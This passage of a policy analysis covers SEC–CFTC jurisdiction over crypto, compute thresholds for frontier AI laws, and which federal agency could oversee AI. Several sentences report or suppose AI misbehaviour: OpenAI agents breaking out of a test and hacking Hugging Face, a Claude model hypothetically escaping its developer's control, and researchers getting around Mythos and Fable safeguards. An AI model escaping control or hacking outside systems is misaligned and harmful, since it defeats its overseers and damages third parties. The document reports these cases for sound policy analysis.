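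There is a case for a larger package. AI developers want Congress to override state laws, many Democrats want binding safety duties, and neither side has much reason to concede without getting something in return, so a bill may need both parts to pass. Two crypto bills are also a small sample, and public anger after a disaster can push Congress to pass a broad law quickly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a major law on corporate accounting, within weeks of WorldCom's admission of fraud in June 2002, though the collapse of FTX did not lead to a similarly quick crypto law.

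The most promising bill would therefore cover one subject, name one lead agency and include only the trades needed to reach 60 votes. Its drafters would still have to choose carefully what to leave out. If they left out internal use, for example, then to cover it later Congress would have to fight companies that had built their business around the exemption.

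## What agencies can settle without a new law

While Congress argued over the Clarity Act, the SEC and the CFTC began to settle parts of the boundary between their jurisdictions themselves. Agencies can do this fairly quickly if each already has some power over the subject, but they cannot give themselves power that Congress withheld. A dispute over mortgages and stock indexes showed this forty years earlier.

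### Two boundaries before crypto

Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over futures in 1974, when most were on crops and metals. Exchanges soon listed futures on financial assets too. In 1981 the SEC let a Chicago exchange list options on certificates backed by home mortgages. A rival, the Chicago Board of Trade, already listed futures on those certificates under the CFTC's supervision, and it sued to block the decision.

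That December, SEC chairman John Shad and CFTC chairman Philip Johnson announced a compromise, now known as the Shad–Johnson Accord. The SEC would regulate options on securities and on stock indexes. The CFTC would regulate futures on broad indexes such as the S&P 500, and options on those futures. The chairmen could not agree on futures on a single company's stock, so the accord banned them while the agencies studied the matter.

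Although the accord assigned options like these to the SEC, a federal appeals court ruled for the Chicago Board of Trade in March 1982 because the existing statute did not give the SEC that authority. The accord became law only when Congress enacted it, in October 1982 and January 1983.

The accord worked well for the products it was designed for, and trading in index futures grew enormously. But the temporary ban on single-stock futures lasted until December 2000, when Congress put them under both agencies. Trading began in November 2002, after the agencies agreed on the size of the deposit traders must put down. It never became popular, and the only American exchange still offering these futures closed in 2020.

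New products also kept appearing. In 1989 the same appeals court had to classify "index participations", which tracked the value of a stock index and had features of both a stock and a future. Judge Frank Easterbrook compared this to deciding "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes". He concluded that index participations were futures, so only the CFTC had authority over them. The stock exchanges that had listed them with the SEC's approval had to stop offering them.

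Congress drew another boundary in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over "security-based swaps", such as those on a single company's debt. The act also required the agencies to define the main terms together by mid-July 2011. They jointly defined the types of dealers in April 2012 and the products that July, about a year late. Swap dealers began registering with the CFTC at the end of 2012, but dealers in security-based swaps did not start registering with the SEC until late 2021. The SEC's slow work on its own rules probably explains most of that gap.

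If the agencies missed their deadline, Congress had allowed either one to ask the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial regulators, to pick one side's position or impose a compromise. Neither appears to have asked. A tie-breaker that an agency must request does little if both agencies are content to wait.

### The crypto agreements and proposals of 2025–2026

| Date | Document | Status in early December 2026 | What could end it |
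|---|---|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | Joint statement by the two agencies' leaders | No legal force | A change of policy at either agency |
| March 11, 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | In effect but not binding | 30 days' notice from either agency |
| March 17, 2026 | Interpretation of "security" | In effect but not binding on courts | A new interpretation, without public comment |
| August 18, 2026 | Proposed Regulation Crypto Assets | Comments closed October 20 | A decision not to adopt it |
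| October 5, 2026 | CFTC notice on crypto exchanges | Comments open until December 14 | A decision not to proceed |

The September 2025 statement mainly announced a change of attitude. According to Riely and colleagues, it said poor coordination had left innovative products in what SEC chairman Paul Atkins called a regulatory "no man's land".

The SEC and CFTC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which replaced a 2018 agreement mostly about swaps, is more specific. The agencies intend to clarify product definitions through joint interpretations and rules. If both plan to examine the same firm, they will consider coordinating the examination, and they will share what they find. They will try to consult at the start of any investigation where their authority may overlap, if possible before either sends a "Wells notice", a warning that staff may recommend charges. If both sue, they will discuss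 the charges, the timing and what to tell the public.

Such consultation might have helped in 2023, when the CFTC called BUSD a commodity and the SEC sued ten weeks later, alleging it was a security. But either agency could still have gone ahead, because the memorandum creates no binding obligations and leaves information sharing to each agency's "sole discretion". Its examination terms mainly cover firms registered with both agencies. A spot exchange registered with neither undergoes no federal market examination that the agencies could coordinate, so the memorandum would not have let the CFTC inspect FTX US.

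Six days later the agencies published the guidance that appeared in the Federal Register as the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). It sorts crypto assets into five categories:

- Digital commodities, whose value comes from the operation of a working network and from supply and demand.
- Digital collectibles, such as digital art and "meme coins" based on internet jokes.
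- Digital tools, such as tickets and memberships.
- Stablecoins, which may or may not be securities.
- Digital securities, such as a share of stock recorded on a blockchain.

Tokens in the first three categories are not securities in themselves, though a company can still sell one as part of an investment contract. The SEC named sixteen examples of digital commodities, including Bitcoin, ether and XRP, the token in its long case against Ripple. It chose them because each already had a futures contract on an exchange that the CFTC supervises.

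In a footnote, the SEC also classified LBRY's token as a digital commodity, although it had persuaded a judge in 2022 that LBRY sold the token as a security. The two positions are compatible because LBRY's sales came with promises about what the company would build, and the SEC now treats those promises as separate from the token. On this view, a token can leave the investment contract once the company has either fulfilled its promises or failed to do so. For the storage network in the earlier example, the main question would be whether the company had delivered what it promised, which is easier to check than how much buyers still relied on its founders.

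The SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) would turn part of this approach into binding rules. A new project could sell up to $5 million of tokens over four years without full registration. A larger one could raise up to $20 million a year under one tier or $75 million a year under another, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The storage company's $40 million sale would fit within the $75 million limit. The proposal would also override state registration requirements for these offerings and for some resales.

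Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, a company could file a form certifying that it had completed its promised managerial work or permanently stopped it. If the company met the conditions, the SEC's rules would treat the token as no longer subject to the investment contract. An exchange could rely on that dated filing instead of guessing when the founders' work stopped mattering to the token. Paul Hastings' *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* gives October 20 as the end of the comment period. The commissioners must vote on a final version before any of it takes effect.

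The CFTC started later, in August, when its chairman, Michael Selig, told staff to look for rules they could write under existing law because he was concerned that the Clarity Act would stall (Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026)). The October notice relies on a provision that treats retail customers' purchases of commodities on credit much like futures. Such purchases must therefore take place on a CFTC-regulated exchange unless the seller actually delivers the commodity within 28 days.

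The CFTC's preliminary reading would extend that provision to customers who are offered credit but pay in full. If their tokens then stay on the exchange as an entry in its books, the agency may consider them undelivered, according to Morgan Lewis. This could bring many ordinary purchases under federal supervision, but an exchange could avoid the CFTC if it stopped offering credit.

It is also unclear how many exchanges would sign up. The CFTC explained in 2020 what counts as delivery of a digital asset, yet no exchange it regulates listed retail crypto contracts in the next five years, according to Katten's *CFTC Launches Listed Spot Crypto Trading Initiative*. One small exchange, Bitnomial, did so in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026), Selig now says that major derivatives exchanges may add spot crypto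 and that new companies want to register. The October notice contains no rule text, so the CFTC would have to publish a proposal and take comments again before adopting a binding rule.

### What a later chair or a court could undo

Atkins and Selig, both Trump appointees, signed the memorandum, and a successor to either could end it with a letter. The SEC has said it may revise the interpretation. It needed no public comment to issue the interpretation and would need none to withdraw it.

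The SEC has already reversed crypto guidance without a new law. In 2022 its staff published an accounting bulletin that advised firms holding customers' crypto to put it on their own balance sheets, which made holding it more expensive for banks. Both chambers of Congress voted to overturn the bulletin in 2024, but President Biden vetoed their resolution. SEC staff then withdrew the bulletin in the first days of the Trump administration, as Stewart recounts.

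The lawyer Peter Malyshev points out that a final rule is harder to reverse, because the agency must go through the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking process again. A rule also protects companies better. Under the Securities Act, a company that follows an SEC rule in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That protection is written for rules and regulations, so a company that relies on the March interpretation may not have it.

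Courts could also disagree with the SEC. The agency acknowledges that its interpretation does not replace *Howey*, and after *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to it. A buyer who lost money on a token could sue the seller, and the judge could find an investment contract where the SEC found none. A state attorney general could also sue under state law, as Letitia James did in the KuCoin case.

The SEC's proposed exemptions would probably survive a challenge, because Congress expressly allowed the agency to exempt transactions from registration when this serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. The CFTC's plan looks weaker. Its reading has some basis in the text, since the provision it relies on mentions trades "offered" on credit. But the agency would be applying a law about borrowed money to customers who hadn't borrowed any, after Congress had spent four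 years debating whether to give it authority over that market.

Representative French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee and sponsored the Clarity Act, argues that only a change in the law will last. The SEC's recent history supports him, since new leaders dropped its main lawsuits within months. A company planning to spend years building an exchange needs rules that can outlast one administration.

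Others reply that agency rules are quicker to correct. The Shad–Johnson ban on single-stock futures was supposed to be temporary, but Congress took about 18 years to lift it. An agency that adopted a bad definition of "digital commodity" could replace it in a year or two. This is a good argument for letting agencies update technical details, but a much weaker one for letting them settle which agency is in charge, because companies cannot easily plan when their regulator may change after each election.

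### When shared authority helps

In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that Congress can deliberately use overlap between agencies, questioning the common view that each subject should go to one agency because two will waste money and confuse companies. Two agencies may compete to do the job well, and each can tell Congress things about the problem that the other would not report. If one is short of staff or too friendly with the industry, the other can still act. Gersen also described "underlap", where Congress leaves part of a subject to no agency. Bitcoin's spot market is a later example.

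Whether a second agency adds safety depends on how it affects the first. Suppose one inspector misses a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. Two inspectors who work independently would both miss it only 1 percent of the time. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and each misses the flaw 40 percent of the time, both will miss it 16 percent of the time, which is more often than one careful inspector would. Two inspectors are also likely to make the same mistakes if they rely on the same test or on the company's own data.

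In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that Congress more often gives agencies related parts of one problem than exactly the same job. The agencies' decisions can therefore conflict or leave gaps even when little work is duplicated. Because merging agencies is rarely practical, Freeman and Rossi concentrated on ways to coordinate them, including duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint rules and supervision by the president. They thought agreements like the SEC–CFTC memorandum were useful but weak, because outsiders generally cannot enforce them.

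One of their main examples was a joint rule on cars. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates fuel economy. A car that burns less fuel also emits less greenhouse gas, but separate standards could still have pushed carmakers toward different designs. The White House announced a plan for matching standards in May 2009, and the agencies issued them in April 2010. The SEC and the CFTC took about two years to issue their swap definitions. The car regulators had a president who wanted a quick result and an industry that wanted one national standard.

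Gersen's case for overlap is strongest for investigations and tests, where a second agency can catch what the first missed. Overlap does more harm when two agencies can each decide what a product is and what license it needs. Riely and colleagues note that existing rules generally kept securities and other crypto assets off the same platform. An exchange therefore could not satisfy both agencies simply by registering with each.

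### Coordination tools for an AI statute

Agencies could settle much less about frontier AI on their own than about crypto. The SEC and the CFTC each had broad powers they could adjust, whereas CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and the FTC mainly acts against deceptive or unfair practices. A memorandum between CAISI and the FTC could let CAISI's engineers help the FTC's lawyers with a case. But neither a memorandum nor voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026 would give either office the power to inspect a model before release.

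Congress would have to grant the power first. It could write coordination tools into the same statute, so that they did not depend on two officials getting along.

| Tool | What the statute would have to specify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | Which agencies the lead agency must ask, how long they have to reply, and a duty to answer their objections in public | The lead agency asks but changes nothing |
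| Joint rule | Which terms the agencies must define together, and who decides if they disagree | Long delays |
| Deadline with a default | A date, and a rule that applies automatically if the agencies miss it | A poor default stays in force |
| Ruling on coverage | Who can ask whether a developer or model is covered, when the agency must answer, and which court hears appeals | Too many requests for a small staff |
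| Shared test results | Which results agencies must share, who may see them, and penalties for leaks | Theft of secrets or dangerous information |

A duty to consult is the least burdensome of these and suits most rules. Congress should require joint rules only where two agencies must use the same definition, because joint rulemaking lets each agency hold up the other. The swap rules also show that a deadline is not enough. If Congress wrote a simple definition of "frontier developer" into the statute as the default, the law would work from the start even if the agencies never agreed on a better one.

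Under Dodd-Frank, when a new derivative has features of both a security and a future, the SEC or the CFTC can ask the other to rule on its status within 120 days, and can then challenge the ruling in a federal appeals court. An AI statute could give developers the same right to ask whether they are covered, which crypto companies never had. The agency would need enough technical staff to answer on time, and the statute would have to make the agency's rulings binding on other federal agencies.

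The rules for sharing test results would need the most careful drafting. A report on how a model could help someone attack a power grid would be useful to several agencies, but also to criminals, so Congress would have to limit access to cleared staff with secure computers, and pay for both. It could save developers work by requiring agencies to accept one set of documents from each developer. But for the most dangerous abilities, it should let a second agency run its own tests, since two agencies that read the same report will probably miss the same things.

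## Defining which AI models and developers are covered

Under the *Howey* test, a token's legal status depended partly on what its founders were still doing, so it could change without anyone noticing. Frontier AI laws mostly use a simpler measure, the number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. But that number is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below the threshold in the main American laws.

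### The definitions in four laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July 22 text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts.

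A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained such a model or started to. Two higher tiers, with heavier duties, depend on the company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the past 36 months. In November, Representative Trahan released an updated bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as adding a federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that builds better AI.

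California's SB 53, whose text is on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, defines a frontier model in nearly the same way, except that it counts "other material modifications". The law's only higher tier depends on revenue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million to answer opponents. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law.

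Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The American laws use their compute thresholds alone to determine which models are covered.

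| Law | Model line (operations) | Higher tiers for developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Over 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million a year |
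| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | None based on revenue or spending |

### Estimating the number of operations

Engineers usually estimate training computation with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust them. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

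Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the EU threshold but only about a third of the American one. The developer would have to train a model of that size on about 84 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

A developer knows both numbers, but outsiders have to guess from clues such as prices and chip supplies. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he concluded that several of them probably took less than 10^26. Guessing is hard partly because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. Older chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the American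 definitions count both the same, so someone who knew exactly which chips a company used, and for how long, could still be wrong by a factor of two.

Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must prefer ones that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but outsiders can't easily verify it unless the law also requires developers to report their figures and lets someone check them.

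### What complicates the count

Suppose the developer in the example moves on to reinforcement learning, and the model generates 45 trillion tokens of practice answers. Training on those answers takes another 5.4 × 10^25 operations by the same formula, bringing the total to 9.0 × 10^25, still below the American line. But generating the answers takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 1.8 × 10^25. If those operations count too, the total is 10.8 × 10^25 and the model is over the line.

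SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes the computing a model uses to generate answers during training. It is less clear whether this includes generating answers the developer discards, or running a second model to grade the answers.

A law that left out reinforcement learning would miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted unseen text about equally well after their first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

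Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", is harder to count. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion. Training the student takes only 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in the table, though the student may pick up much of the teacher's skill. Generating the tokens takes another 2 × 10^25. The preamble to the EU's act counts "synthetic data generation", so the EU total would be 2.3 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The student would stay well below 10^26 either way, unless an American law also counted the teacher's own training. Counting that training would cover many cheap models from small companies. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a middle course, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if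 the computing cost more than $5 million.

Developers also keep updating the same model. If the first version takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train and each update takes another 2.5 × 10^25, the model's total passes the American threshold during the third update. The developer then takes on new legal duties for what customers may see as a minor improvement.

The FRONTIER Act's July text makes this case needlessly hard by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed", such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Those changes need little or no training, so the definition makes no sense in a count of training operations. It is also circular, because a modification has to be to a frontier model and the count decides whether the model is one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning probably count anyway, since the bill names them. But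 a developer that resumed the original kind of training on new text could argue that this was not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a substantial modification. Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic resume training in this way. The bill would require the Commerce Department to set criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but it would be safer for Congress to fix the definition itself.

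Two companies could also split a model's training. One trains the model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to an unrelated company, which uses another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but SB 53 covers a developer only if that developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and neither company has. The FRONTIER Act has a similar condition.

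The condition is reasonable, because without it a graduate student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a large model from the internet might become a frontier developer. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines handle this better. They generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. That rule would cover the second company in the example but not the student.

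### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN quotes Kaplan as saying that many took "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The result therefore doesn't come from counting only the first stage of training.

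Many people had expected the opposite. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), pointed out that growing investment and faster computers could push more models over the compute threshold, so that SB 53 would cover more developers than intended. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) came closer, observing that better training methods could produce riskier models below 10^26 and that DeepSeek's latest models were already below it, although CAISI had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

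Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under the American definitions. Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, and one such model is enough to qualify. But some important duties apply to particular models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer would have to publish a report when it deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations escaped Anthropic's control, the Secretary could not use that power, however dangerous the model was. Much of what SB 53 and RAISE require also applies only to models above the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but it could stop doing so.

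A new competitor might avoid the American laws altogether. For example, a company might earn $6 billion and spend $12 billion on AI development over three years, but never use more than 8 × 10^25 operations on one model. It would have no duties as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, despite looking like a very large one, because the bill applies its revenue and spending tests only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

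The EU would presume that the same company's best model was covered. Anthropic's disclosure matters less in the EU, because a model trained with well under 10^26 operations can still exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. Some of the Claude models that took "considerably less" may fall below that threshold too, and they would be covered only if the Commission designated them.

The American line may also become outdated quickly. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied figures from 13 OpenAI models on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. From these figures alone, we can't tell how much of the change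 came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much from each operation. If so, a developer could now use 10^26 operations to build a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 a year earlier.

Computation still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A first filter should catch too many models rather than too few. The American laws set the threshold high enough to exempt nearly everyone, and then use it alone to decide who is covered.

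A law that defines models well can still miss harmful events if it defines those events narrowly. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Other ways to decide who is covered

Congress could use a different trigger, or more than one. The ratings below assume Congress writes the trigger clearly into the statute. "Cost of mistakes" means the harm done when the law fails to cover a dangerous developer or burdens a harmless one.

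| Trigger | Predictability for developers | Ease of avoidance | Cost of mistakes | Survival in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | High | Easy with efficient training | High | Likely |
| Revenue | High | Easy for a lab that sells nothing | High | Likely |
| Development spending | High | Fairly hard | Moderate | Likely |
| Tested capabilities | Low before training ends | Depends on who runs the tests | Low with good tests | Less certain |
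| Agency designation | Low | Hard | Depends on the agency | Uncertain in each case |
| Compute threshold an agency can move | Fairly high | Fairly hard | Moderate | Likely, if Congress grants the power |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the best-known case for regulating large developers instead of individual models. It proposes identifying those developers by something like their spending on AI research and development. Some of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and what it does with unreleased models, and a single training run provides little information about that behavior.

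Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the argument for a spending test. A company can train each model cheaply and still spend heavily on experiments, failed runs and staff. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably paid for serving customers, but a spending test would be very unlikely to miss Anthropic.

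Such a test would also cover some companies that pose little risk. A carmaker might spend $2 billion on self-driving software without training a general-purpose model. Congress could exclude such companies by covering only those that develop foundation models. A low spending threshold could also cover many companies with no prospect of building a frontier model. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

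Revenue is easier to check than development spending, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But a lab that keeps its best model for its own use may have little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending for its higher tiers, so a lab with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. Congress could solve this by basing the tiers on spending alone.

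The bill's definition of an affiliate also needs attention because it covers only companies that control another company, or are controlled by one, "through an intermediary". Business laws usually say "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill would not count the revenue and spending of a subsidiary that a developer owns directly, which is the most common kind. A judge might reject this odd result, but after *Loper Bright* an agency could not count on courts to defer to it if it read the missing words into the text.

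Testing a model's abilities comes closest to measuring the danger the law is meant to prevent. A statute could cover any model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, however little computation its training took. But the developer would not know whether the statute covered a model until after building it, and by then thieves could already have stolen it. A developer that ran its own tests could also choose lenient ones. Tests also go out of date. Lorica notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while pretraining loss has held up as a measure of progress.

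Loss would be a poor legal trigger on its own, though. GPT-4o and o3 show how much it can miss. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, so another company's figure would not be comparable. Lorica also relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is harder to do safely. Capability tests are more useful for deciding what a developer must do once the law covers it.

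An agency could instead designate developers one at a time. Companies would find this hard to evade, because the agency can respond to whatever they have done, but it is slow and invites lawsuits. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate large financial companies for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge threw out the designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. Congress had clearly granted the power, but the council still had to justify each use of it. An AI agency would have to defend its designations against some of the richest companies in the world, and a model might be obsolete before the case ended.

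Letting an agency adjust a numerical threshold for everyone would be quicker. The FRONTIER Act expressly delegates this choice to the Commerce Department, as *Loper Bright* still allows, and sets a sensible standard. Each threshold should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the department may only raise the thresholds, and more efficient training is a reason to lower the one for compute.

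The power to raise a threshold makes more sense for dollar amounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 billion on computing and infrastructure about every nine days. As the industry spends more, a fixed threshold of $1 billion over three years will cover more and more ordinary companies. Congress seems to have only this way of becoming outdated in mind.

In California, by contrast, only the legislature can raise or lower SB 53's coverage threshold. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027. Even if the legislature adopted those recommendations in its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would not take effect until January 2028. That would be more than three years after DeepSeek published its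 V3 model, which took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, by the company's own figures.

In November 2026, California's government proposed going much further by setting baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Efficient models would no longer escape coverage by falling below a threshold. But the standards would also cover thousands of companies that adapt other people's models, so the requirements for most of those companies would have to be very light.

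The burden of covering too many developers depends on what the law requires of them. Publishing a short report takes little effort, but giving an outside organization continuous access to company records takes much more. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, a manageable number for simple reporting. Congress could therefore use 10^25 as the threshold for registration and reports, and reserve heavier duties for developers that spend a great deal or whose models do alarmingly well on tests. A developer should be covered if it crosses either the compute or the spending threshold, so that it can't avoid the law by training efficiently. The lead agency should be able to raise or lower both thresholds, with notice, and exempt a company that shows it poses little risk. This would be less predictable than a single fixed number, but a developer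 would still know before training whether it had to register.

### "Super Intelligence" and "precursor" traits

A label can make it less clear which AI systems are covered. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but the order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). An agency could therefore call a spam filter "Super Intelligence" in a memo, while the statutes that apply to the filter still use the ordinary definition of AI, which the FRONTIER Act also adopts.

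The order does little harm as long as Congress keeps the label "superintelligence" out of its laws. Researchers use the word for AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. If Congress put it in a statute without defining it, a judge would have to choose between a meaning that may cover no existing system and one that covers almost every computer program that makes predictions.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with the "precursor" traits it lists. Including precursors makes sense because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. But *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) argues that the traits describe systems people already use.

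A law that defines covered models by a list of traits may cover more models than its drafters intended. An ability that only one laboratory's model has when a committee drafts a bill may be in a free app by the time the bill becomes law. Covering too much is more serious in a ban than in a reporting law, because a company that misjudged whether it was covered would have to withdraw its product, and a criminal statute must give fair notice of what it forbids. Drafters could reduce the risk by tying each trait to a named test and a minimum score, and by checking which existing products would reach that score.

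In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need careful wording. The California governor's office describes the danger as a model that can design its own successor "without human input". If Congress used those words, a developer might escape the ban by having one engineer approve each step, but without them the ban could cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a line of training code.

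## Choosing the federal agency for frontier AI

Once Congress has decided which developers a law covers, it has to choose an agency to oversee them. In the crypto dispute, two agencies claimed the same tokens. Several federal bodies work on frontier AI, but none has general power to inspect a model before release or to make a developer fix a dangerous one. The situation in late 2026 therefore resembles that of Bitcoin's spot market, which nobody supervised, more than the dispute over ether. The bills in Congress could still create a rivalry, because they assign oversight to different offices.

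### What each federal body can do now

| Body | Relevant power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests models for dangerous abilities | The developer must agree |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce | Requires licenses to export chips and other technology | Little power over use inside the United States |
| FTC | Sues over deceptive or unfair practices | Usually acts after the harm |
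| Energy Department | Tests models at its national laboratories and controls secret nuclear weapons information | The developer must agree to the tests |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Warns companies about attacks and gives security orders to civilian federal agencies | Generally cannot give orders to developers |
| FBI and Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute hacking and theft | Need evidence of a crime |
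| Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Set terms for the models they buy and watch foreign threats | No general authority over private developers |
| Regulators of particular industries | Set rules for AI in medical devices, cars, banks and so on | Seldom reach the company that made the underlying model |

CAISI, which probably knows the most about testing these models, seems to have a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two senators used that name in an October 13 letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

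The industry regulators have real power over a narrow range of uses. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an AI tool for reading X-rays off the market. But the company that trained the general-purpose model inside the tool doesn't need the agency's approval if it makes no medical claims for the model.

Export control is the closest thing to a binding federal power over a frontier model. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which requires a license for a particular export without a new rule. In August 2022 it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026 about its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If that is right, officials used a foreign trade law to address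 a safety problem, though that law would do little about misuse of the same models within the United States.

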